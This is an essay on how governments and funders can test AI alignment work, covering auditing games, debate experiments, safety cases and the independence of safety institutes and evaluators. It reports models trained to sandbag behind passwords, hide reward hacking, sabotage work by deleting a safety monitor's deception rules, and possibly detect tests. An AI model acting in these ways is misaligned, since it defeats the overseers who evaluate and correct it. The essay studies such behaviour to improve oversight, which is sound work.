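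A tester can more closely imitate an accidental flaw by training it indirectly. In one setup in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the model is trained only on examples of agreeing with users who are right. The tester then checks whether it also agrees with users who are wrong. The tester knows what to look for, even though none of the examples showed that behavior. This seems a better basis for a competition than training the bad behavior directly, although the tester still has to think of the flaw first.

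### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team prepares models and another has to find out what is wrong with them without knowing how the first team made them. This tests people as well as tools. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its own reward system and to conceal this, then gave it to four teams. Three of them discovered the hidden objective.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means a model hides what it can do, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

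The blue team, also three or four people, had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and read the models' internal signals. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three honest models for sandbaggers. Without being told these results, it then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. This time it classified two correctly, compared with the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

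Some of the methods were better than the final score suggests. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so the blue team couldn't treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do could use this method without deciding whether the model was hiding anything.

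In January 2026 Anthropic reported a much better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur deleted the monitor's rules for detecting deception. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours.

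The automated auditor on its own would have found only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it did not show up in the averages or the overall summary. The human found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

The two studies differ mainly in how hard the models were to catch. Anthropic's saboteurs were not trained to hide from an audit, and some wrote about their secret goal in their reasoning. AISI's red team designed its models to defeat the auditors. A claim that an audit catches saboteurs therefore means little unless it describes the saboteurs used in the test.

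All these games were also very small. Someone who tossed a coin for each of Anthropic's five models would have had a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right. To estimate a success rate to within about ten percentage points, a program would need roughly 100 models. AISI's auditors spent 48 person-hours per model, so 100 models would take 4,800 hours, or two to three years of work for one person. Preparing the models would cost more, but a program with IARPA's usual budget could afford it. The program would need new auditors or new models for each round, because people can't repeat a game once they know the answers.

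### Non-experts who supervise and experts who check

Researchers can partly test ways of supervising work that nobody can check today, because some people can check things that others can't. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an experiment called sandwiching. Non-experts use a method to supervise a model on a task they couldn't reliably judge alone. Experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result.

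*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures a method by the gap that remains between non-expert and expert supervision. Suppose non-experts reach 50% accuracy alone and experts reach 90%. A method that brings the non-experts to 70% closes half the gap. In the 2022 experiment, people who could question a language model did better than unaided people or the model alone, but *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in other studies the benefit depended heavily on the task.

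In a newer paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. They ran several studies on unfamiliar topics such as mirror life, with 507 people in total. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

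Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Groups of judges using weighted votes had the best result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

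AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. This is a concern for governments that want to automate oversight because human judges are slow and expensive. Human judges' accuracy of 57.6% was itself not much better than guessing between two answers.

These experiments suit a scored program because they have real ground truth and can show that an oversight method fails. However, they can't show that a method will still work when no expert exists. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a discouraging result from a study of four oversight games. Debate did best, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system got stronger.

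Bowkis and colleagues suggest also taking answers from research problems that people solved after a model's training data ended. A tester could give non-experts and an AI system the early notes from such a project and see whether they reach the right conclusion. As in IARPA's forecasting tournament, later events supply the answer. The number of such problems is limited, though, and they include only those that people managed to solve.

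### Proofs

A proof can cover cases that no tester thought of, and it can show that a goal is impossible. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that certain kinds of model can contain undetectable backdoors, which no number of failed detectors could have shown. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on mathematical guarantees for AI.

But proofs about oversight depend partly on assumptions about people. Formal studies of debate have shown that a simple checking procedure can catch a dishonest AI system with only a few human judgments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers the case where the person doing the checking may do it badly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and both rates have to be supplied for each application.

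If these are at most 10% and 5%, a false claim has at most a 15% chance of surviving one round. If three rounds are independent, its chance of surviving all of them is at most 0.15³, or about 0.3%. But if one reviewer in 20 misunderstands the claim in the same way every time, the chance could stay near 5% however many rounds there are. Someone therefore has to measure the human error rate, and for work beyond human ability that again requires an answer key.

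A program could grade proofs, since a proof is either valid or invalid, but people would still have to judge whether the theorem addresses the danger that worries them.

### Written arguments for safety

Most decisions about advanced AI will probably rest on many kinds of evidence. A developer can combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and ask outsiders to review it. Even when nobody can score the conclusion against a known answer, reviewers can find missing evidence, contradictions and assumptions that the developer didn't notice.

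Bowkis and colleagues worry about how reviewers combine the evidence. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds and each paper halves the odds of scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 50 times as high. A reviewer who treated the papers as independent would therefore be far too confident that the model is not scheming, even if every paper were sound on its own terms.

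Reviewers may not notice the shared assumption, especially if they hold it too, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. A diagram of which pieces of evidence depend on which would help only with the dependencies that somebody has identified.

A government can at least test the reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another tries to find them with AI assistance. A government could run this as a scored competition to learn which kinds of mistake reviewers miss. The scores would not measure how often real safety cases are wrong, because developers may make mistakes that the first team didn't think to hide.

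### Heilmeier, Licklider and the case for open-ended money

Audits, oversight experiments and error-hunting games can all be scored, but much alignment research would not fit any of them. Funders disagree about what to do with such work, and DARPA had much the same argument about AI itself in the 1970s.

J. C. R. Licklider was the first head of DARPA's computing office, in the early 1960s. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the office then took a broad view of military usefulness, reasoning that what was good for the nation would be good for DARPA. In a passage quoted there, the historians Roland and Shiman write that a manager such as Licklider might simply telephone a researcher and ask if he or she wanted to do a project.

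George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from the end of 1974 to 1977, wanted to know what the agency was getting for its money. In an interview with DARPA (2007), he recalled AI researchers telling him that his job was to get the money to them. They expected funding without proposals and sent no reports he could use to judge their progress. He applied the questions that IARPA still uses, including the one about midterm and final exams. When asked how many projects had survived the questions, he said that a better question was how many had changed.

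Licklider was by then back at the computing office and opposed much of the change. His side could point to useful results from the office's earlier funding, including time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, Les Earnest of Stanford's AI laboratory objected to milestones because "there's no way to schedule discoveries."

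Heilmeier had successes of his own. He asked AI researchers to identify Morse code operators by their style of tapping and to automate reading sonar traces, and he said both efforts went reasonably well. His best example was the first stealth aircraft. Its designers accepted poor flying performance to make it very hard to see on radar, borrowed a flight control system from the F-16, and aimed to fly it within two years.

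Neither record is strong evidence, because each side cites its successes and nobody has a list of comparable projects that failed. The ARPANET was also a fairly definite engineering project, so it is an imperfect example of open-ended research. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that the growth of AI depended largely on public money, most of it from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department, but the money paid for both long-term research and short-term systems.

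Heilmeier's own regrets may be the best evidence for the other side. He said he had concentrated so much on a few big projects that perhaps he should have spent more time on computer science. He explained that stealth started from a clear principle, whereas in computing "there were inventions that had to be made" and the work took longer. That suggests being more patient until somebody has the basic idea, and then demanding a final exam.

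By that standard, much of alignment research is closer to the computing of the 1960s than to stealth. Researchers don't have an agreed way to describe a model's goals, let alone read them. If a funder insists on a score too early, researchers will probably move to questions that can be scored, and the others will get less attention.

But the comparison with Licklider is less reassuring than it looks. People used time-sharing and could see that it worked, whereas a wrong theory about the goals of future AI systems might attract followers for years without anything obvious going wrong. Licklider's office had also funded AI research for about a decade before Heilmeier arrived, and alignment researchers may not have that long.

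Funders can set demanding requirements for research without requiring a numerical score. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) set detailed conditions for each of 21 research areas (the funder has since been renamed Coefficient Giving). For example, anyone who proposed to build backdoored models had to assume an attacker with full control of the weights and aim for backdoors that are hard to detect or remove. The conditions excluded easy versions of the problem without specifying what the researchers should find.

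Funders can reasonably ask theorists most of Heilmeier's questions too. Theorists should be able to explain without jargon what they are trying to do, what is new about it and what would change if they succeeded. The exam for their work could be a proof, a counterexample to a rival's definition, or a prediction that another group can test on real models. A funder such as the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project could ask for one of these before renewing a grant, and pay a skeptical group to look for flaws in it.

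## AI safety institutes and independent testing

Testers must be free to report what they find. IARPA protects this freedom by keeping its testers separate from its research teams. AI safety institutes have a harder job because the models they test belong to companies that can refuse to share them.

Whether a tester is independent depends on four questions, and a tester can do well on one of them and badly on another:

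- Who pays the tester? A tester that lives on a company's fees may hesitate to criticize its model.
- Who builds the test? A company that chooses the questions can leave out the ones its model gets wrong.
- Who can see the model? Chatting with a released model reveals much less than studying its weights, its reasoning or versions still inside the company.
- Who may publish? A tester could find a serious problem and have no right to tell anyone.

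IARPA's testers are independent of the research teams but not of IARPA. In TrojAI, IARPA paid the testers, and outsiders would have been freer to ask whether it had picked the right problem. The testers made the test models, so they could see everything in them. The final report was less independent than the testing, because the program manager and the research teams helped write it.

IARPA also has power over the research teams it tests, because a team that refuses a test loses its contract. A company that refuses testing by an AI safety institute may lose nothing.

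When a company tests its own model, it pays for the test, designs it and decides what to publish. The advantage is that its staff can examine the model during training and for as long as they like.

METR, the best-known private evaluator, is a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents and whether their developers could lose control of them. Most of its funding comes from donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, but accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models. The UK AI Security Institute is among its funders, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help.

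| Tester | Who pays | Who builds the test | Who can see the model | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI's test teams | IARPA | the test teams | the test teams, who made it | IARPA, the testers and the research teams |
| UK AI Security Institute | the British government | the institute | the institute, if the company agrees | the institute, as part of the government |
| METR | mostly donors | METR, partly from company data | METR, if the company agrees | METR, sometimes after company redactions |
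| The company itself | the company | the company | the company | the company |

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023, describes itself as a directorate of the government's science department. No law lets it demand a model from a company, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and giving it that power would take legislation.

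The UK's AI Security Institute began as the AI Safety Institute, and ministers renamed it in 2025. In *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, Jennings-Trace saw a change of direction, although the government said the work would stay the same. The institute's research since then mostly supports the government's claim. Its studies of sandbagging and of Mythos 5's attack on a real programmer are about models that do things their makers did not intend, which is a central safety problem.

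UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and in mid-2026 its listed leaders included people who had run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That experience helps them test models well, but it also means that some of them are judging former employers. When the government renamed the institute, it announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and the institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The institute also relies on companies for access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. None of this shows that it goes easy on them, and its report on Mythos 5 was unflattering to Anthropic.

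In September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The institute regained access after 17 days. On October 12 the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest models, after work with the developers and the US government.

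The seventeen-day interruption was short and may have done little harm. But a company could release a model in that time, and the institute's findings would then come too late to affect the release. The institute had no legal right to demand access while it waited.

On the day of that announcement, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, compared the institute's work with early factory inspection. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Britain appointed inspectors to enforce them. There were only four inspectors for thousands of mills, which was far too few. The comparison is useful partly because it shows that the institute, which has plenty of experts, lacks the inspectors' legal right of entry.

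It doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In one study it found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An institute that lost its access could therefore still learn roughly what the leading closed models could do some months earlier. It would learn much less about how a particular closed model behaves, because an open model from another company may have quite different faults.

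The institute can also give the government unwelcome news. In late November 2026, its directors warned the prime minister that existing safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*; reported in The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee on November 30 and said he would publish it that afternoon (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), though a prime minister who disliked the message might have handled it differently.

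Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help write requirements for private testing firms, and Britain's national accreditation body could then certify the firms that meet them. The institute already gives away Inspect, its testing software, and several other national institutes use it. Their proposal could greatly increase the number of qualified testers. But if AI companies hire the certified firms, the firms will depend on those companies for income, so the certification rules would need to cover conflicts of interest as well as technical skill.

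Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies. The European AI Office differs because it also enforces the EU's AI Act.

### CAISI and its parent agency

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, the standards agency that ran TrojAI's test servers. A mid-2025 Federation of American Scientists memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, put CAISI's funding at $10 million a year and called that funding precarious. CAISI worked with companies through voluntary agreements. Members of both parties had introduced bills to establish it in law, and the memo urged the government to study whether CAISI needed new powers to obtain models or demand information.

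According to the memo, CAISI's budget was roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. The comparison is loose because the memo's British figure of £100 million, or about $125 million, was the institute's initial funding and not necessarily a yearly budget. CAISI still had little money by the standards of the field. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that the nonprofit had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, seven times CAISI's annual funding in 2025. Donors may spread the money over several years, but a private evaluator with that much funding can compete strongly for the same experts.

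The memo proposes a larger center with 80 to 150 technical staff and its own high-security computers. The center would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

The computers matter because whoever runs a company's best model during a test must be trusted with the other side's secrets. If the company runs it, the tester has to send over the test questions, which are then no longer sealed. If the tester runs it, the tester needs a copy of the weights, which gives foreign spies another place to steal them from. TrojAI avoided this problem because NIST held the models and the research teams sent in their software. For companies' best models, the memo proposes a small cluster built to withstand attacks by hostile states. It cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with 200,000 in a cluster that xAI used for training.

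Private evaluators face the same danger. METR (2026) says it shares information about unreleased models only with the researchers working on them, who use code names. It still had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

NIST has decades of experience with sealed tests, from the speech recognition work of the 1980s to TrojAI. In July 2026 it launched another program, the AI Technology Evaluation, which Bennet (2026) describes in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. A different part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, runs it. Organizations can offer suitable data for the tests, and developers can volunteer their models. NIST keeps the test data sealed.

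NIST's program aims to speed up innovation and will have four phases. It starts with three image analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST will accept only a few more tests and models while it works out the procedures. None of the first tasks tests whether a model might cause serious harm, since "public safety" here means a field in which people use AI.

NIST could presumably add a sealed safety test later, designed with CAISI's help. But developers that expect to do badly in a voluntary test can stay away, so the models tested might look safer than models in general.

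### Grants for outside research

Institutes also fund outside research. The UK institute does this mainly through the Alignment Project, which the British government launched in July 2025 with about £15 million. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Company backing gives researchers more money and computing power, but it also means that the institute tests the models of one of its funding partners.

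One part of the project's research agenda, the AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, asks researchers to turn the conceptual problems of alignment into tasks that others can measure. Much of it concerns supervising AI systems whose work people can't efficiently judge. Among other things, it asks for:

- Debate questions on which a dishonest AI system can win because its honest opponent has no efficient way to point out the flaw in its argument.
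- Tests in which the judge sees only some of an AI agent's actions, as a stand-in for the limits of human supervision.
- Realistic problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse.
- A benchmark for research advice, with evidence that its scores don't simply follow general progress in AI.

The last two requests are a sensible response to safetywashing because they exclude tests that a company could pass just by training a bigger model. They also describe a useful result in some detail, but the agenda sets no numerical targets for them. An IARPA program manager would probably have to specify how many flawed arguments a method should catch, and by when. Setting such targets would be premature here because nobody has yet built the set of flawed arguments to catch. The Alignment Project is in effect funding some of the scored problems that an IARPA-style program would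 need before it could start.

The institute's other grants are also small by IARPA's standards. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million program that can fund at least 25 projects, at up to £200,000 each, on subjects such as AI misuse and protecting critical systems. Small grants let a funder try many more ideas than a single IARPA program could, which is valuable when nobody knows which questions to ask. But the funder can't learn much by comparing the results of a team that studies misuse with those of a team that studies power grids.

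Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should not fund research at all, because its technical staff are scarce and should do what others can't. The institute already funds research, so the practical question is how much it should fund. Choosing projects and checking their results takes expert time that could go into testing models. IARPA has program managers and outside testers for this work. An institute that ran scored competitions would probably need something similar, or its own model testing would suffer.

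### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic in late 2026 is a good test of how independent a private evaluator can be. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because a company that improves its models much faster has less time to understand each one.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

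METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. One important measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Using models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR thought it possible that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks, and that either could explain the gap.

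Access to unreleased models affected the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. The unreleased models' scores made that argument much harder to defend. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at METR, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

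Publication was the weak point of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

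Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and a safety study that helped rivals speed up would be a poor outcome. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and an outsider can't tell the difference. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the study was worth having even with them. He also supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give lawmakers the evidence without giving it to competitors.

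METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", without saying how close the estimate was. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator had reached 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

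Anthropic gave METR access in August 2026 even though METR had criticized the company's previous report that May. METR had written that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and unclear questions. This is encouraging, but it is only one company, and a company with more to hide might never have invited METR. In early 2026, however, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in giving METR access to their most capable internal models, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes.

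Outsiders could download TrojAI's training models and try the detectors themselves, so they did not have to take IARPA's word for everything. METR's readers, by contrast, have to trust METR on the evidence that mattered most. Its funding rules and record of public criticism are good reasons to trust it, but they can't replace the missing data.

### Current models and rival solutions

Institutes have a clear advantage in being able to test current commercial models. The UK institute published its investigation of Mythos 5 about three months after the incident, having tested the model involved and several newer ones. TrojAI's first round on large language models came more than a year after Meta released LLaMA. A program that makes its own test models will often study smaller and simpler models than the ones companies sell.

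The gap need not be as large as it was in TrojAI. If good open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, as they were on the institute's cyber tests, a program can plant flaws in fairly current models without asking any company. It would still miss faults that come from one company's private training methods.

IARPA's approach has an advantage over an institute's once someone has found a problem. For example, the British researchers couldn't tell whether newer Claude models had become better aligned or just better at recognizing tests. Several approaches might distinguish the two explanations, such as reading a model's internal signals or making tests more realistic. An IARPA-style program could pay a different team to try each approach, compare them on the same models every six months and stop the ones that fail. An institute could do this too, but it would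 need a larger research budget and managers whose main job was to run the competition.

Both AI safety institutes and IARPA are vulnerable to politics. A White House request to companies interrupted the British institute's access to their models, and the office that oversees IARPA has faced cuts. IARPA is less dependent on the companies because it can make its own test models or use open ones. An institute could build up a similar reserve of open models, but it would still have to ask companies for access to their newest closed models.

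In the United States, NIST could connect the two approaches. It houses CAISI, which tests companies' models, and it has already run an IARPA competition. CAISI's staff could tell the designers of a new competition which failures they see in current models, so the designers could plant more realistic ones. The companies would have to agree, because a test based on a confidential failure could reveal it to every participating research team.

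## Classified customers: what secrecy gains and costs

AI companies are not the only ones with secrets to protect. IARPA's customers are intelligence agencies, and a government that copied IARPA for AI safety might worry that the research would disappear behind security clearances. People who raise this worry often run together three different arrangements:

- Classified research: the researchers need clearances and can't publish their methods or results.
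- Classified test data: the researchers may work in the open, but only people with clearances can see the questions or the answers.
- A classified customer: the research is open, and an agency that works in secret uses the results.

IARPA mostly has the third. TrojAI's teams published papers, and anyone could enter its public leaderboard. NIST sealed the test models, but sealing is much milder than classification. A tester hides sealed items only from the people being tested and can publish them afterward. Leaking classified information could damage national security and is punishable by law.

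Secrecy still limits the feedback researchers get from the customer. If an agency tried a TrojAI detector on its contractors' models and found it useless, the team that wrote it might never learn why. The program manager can describe the failure in general terms, but a vague description is hard to learn from.

### What a customer does for a program

A customer gives the program a concrete need to meet. In TrojAI, that need was to check a finished model without its training data, which ruled out methods that rely on that data.

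A customer can also try using the research results. An agency with only one suspect model would immediately discover that it couldn't train a detector that needs hundreds of similar models.

The customer also gives the manager a reason to end a program. If nothing in the program beats the agency's existing tool after two years, the manager can stop the work without deciding whether the science is interesting.

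It is less clear who the customer for AI safety research should be. Intelligence agencies would ask whether someone has tampered with a model they buy, whether it leaks secrets, and how an enemy might fool it. They have money and need the answers, but they can't change how a company trains its models.

AI companies can tell researchers what they need more openly than classified customers can. They would probably want cheap methods that fit into their existing training, and would be less keen on research that might show they should delay a release. A government would also have to ask why it was paying for work that a rich company could fund itself.

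A regulator would need tests that hold up when a company disputes the result, so it would fund better measurement and ways to detect models that hide their abilities. It might care less about theory that won't produce a usable test for ten years.

The public has the most at stake but can't try out a detector or attend a program review, so a safety institute or a legislature would have to act as the customer on its behalf. Such a customer could ask about dangers from systems that nobody has built yet, which other customers have little reason to do, but it would have trouble saying when the research had succeeded or should stop.

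IARPA already looks for interest from more than one agency, and a safety program could likewise seek a mix of customers. For research on unintended goals, at least one customer should be a company that trains large models, because only such companies could use most of the results.

### Outside attackers and unintended goals

The public evidence mostly supports the expectation that intelligence agencies prefer problems that involve an enemy. TrojAI assumed that an attacker had planted the backdoor, and its work on weaknesses that nobody planted was a sideline. None of IARPA's five new programs of 2026 is about safety. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects secret American networks. Its notices about frontier models (NSA, 2026) include a warning that Chinese companies are copying American models and a joint statement with allies about cyber risk.

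The intelligence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 is more mixed. Congress uses this annual bill to authorize the intelligence agencies' spending and direct their work. The Senate Intelligence Committee's version, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would give IARPA two assignments.

IARPA would use frontier models in a closed environment to study what happens when a hostile AI system interacts with the intelligence agencies' own AI systems, and to look for weaknesses.

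The other involves no attacker. IARPA would study how the agencies' own use of AI could contribute to an accidental escalation with another country, for example if software misreads an image and nobody has time to check. It would simulate some of these scenarios and look for ways to prevent them. This is a safety problem even if the model has no goals of its own.

Another section comes closer to addressing unintended goals. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to consider rules for detecting "unexpected behavior" by AI agents that act directly on the agencies' data, logging what the agents do and reversing unauthorized actions. The agencies would also have to review whether their AI tests keep up with the systems they are testing. These are sensible precautions for a user of AI, but they don't fund research into why a model behaves unexpectedly.

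The IARPA assignments are also much smaller than a normal IARPA program. IARPA would have to start within 90 days of the bill becoming law and brief Congress within 180, so the researchers might have only three months before the briefing. The bill doesn't mention rival teams or separate testers, and the work depends on Congress funding it.

How much of this will become law is uncertain. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its bill 14 to 3 in May. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version on July 20, which its chairman said had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". That version would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). When the Senate committee published its written report on August 5, neither version had become law and the Senate's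 was on the calendar for a vote. The previous year's act passed the House in December as part of the annual defense bill, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford, Himes on House Passage of the FY26 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025), and this year's could pass the same way.

Some of the agencies' priorities are classified, so the public ones may be unrepresentative. Judging by the public ones, the agencies care about AI that misbehaves on its own mainly because they want to use AI safely. A program to study where AI's unintended goals come from would probably need a different main customer.

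### What secrecy protects

The strongest case for secrecy is in testing what AI models know about weapons. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear bomb, the tester has to know how to build one, and a good answer key would be dangerous. American law also treats much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, so a company can't simply hire physicists to write the test.

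In August 2025 Anthropic described a way around this. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, had been testing the company's Claude models since 2024. It gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about power stations, medicine or policy. The list was less secret than the knowledge behind it, so Anthropic's engineers could work with it. They used it to build a classifier, which labels conversations as worrying or harmless. They tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts, so the government didn't have to read real users' conversations.

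The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. But if 100 of the prompts were harmless, the true false alarm rate could still be about 3%. Anthropic later found false alarms when it ran the classifier on real conversations, at a time when news from the Middle East had led more people to discuss nuclear weapons.

Outsiders can't check whether the NNSA's list is any good, or whether the prompts that the classifier missed were trivial or the most dangerous. It would be hard to fix this without publishing the list, which would help people evade the classifier. Still, it seems right to me that, in weapons tests generally, the people who already have the secret knowledge should keep it and share only what the engineers need.

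Threat intelligence needs protection for a different reason. An agency may know that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal a model's weights, but publishing a warning could reveal how it knows. Under the Senate bill, the NSA would share such warnings with AI developers in a three-year trial, after removing anything that would expose a source.

Newly discovered flaws also need to stay secret until someone has fixed them. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model found weaknesses in highly secure government computer systems during a test with intelligence agencies (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). People outside the agencies don't need the details of those weaknesses.

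A larger case of this kind became public in December 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

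The secret lasted for months. Then the NSA issued a public warning and guidelines for companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were not affected.

Hiding the mathematics made sense, because attackers could use it at once while organizations take years to replace their encryption. The delay in warning those organizations is harder to judge, because an earlier warning would have given them more time to prepare, but even a vague one might have helped rivals find the mathematics.

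### The NSA as tester and customer

The NSA also has a central part in the government's voluntary program for testing new models. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how it should work:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
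3. The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory license for new models. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He didn't say which companies were taking part or make clear whether the program was fully running. The White House had told developers that the program would leave out open-weight models. The NSA can download those without permission, but only once they are public.

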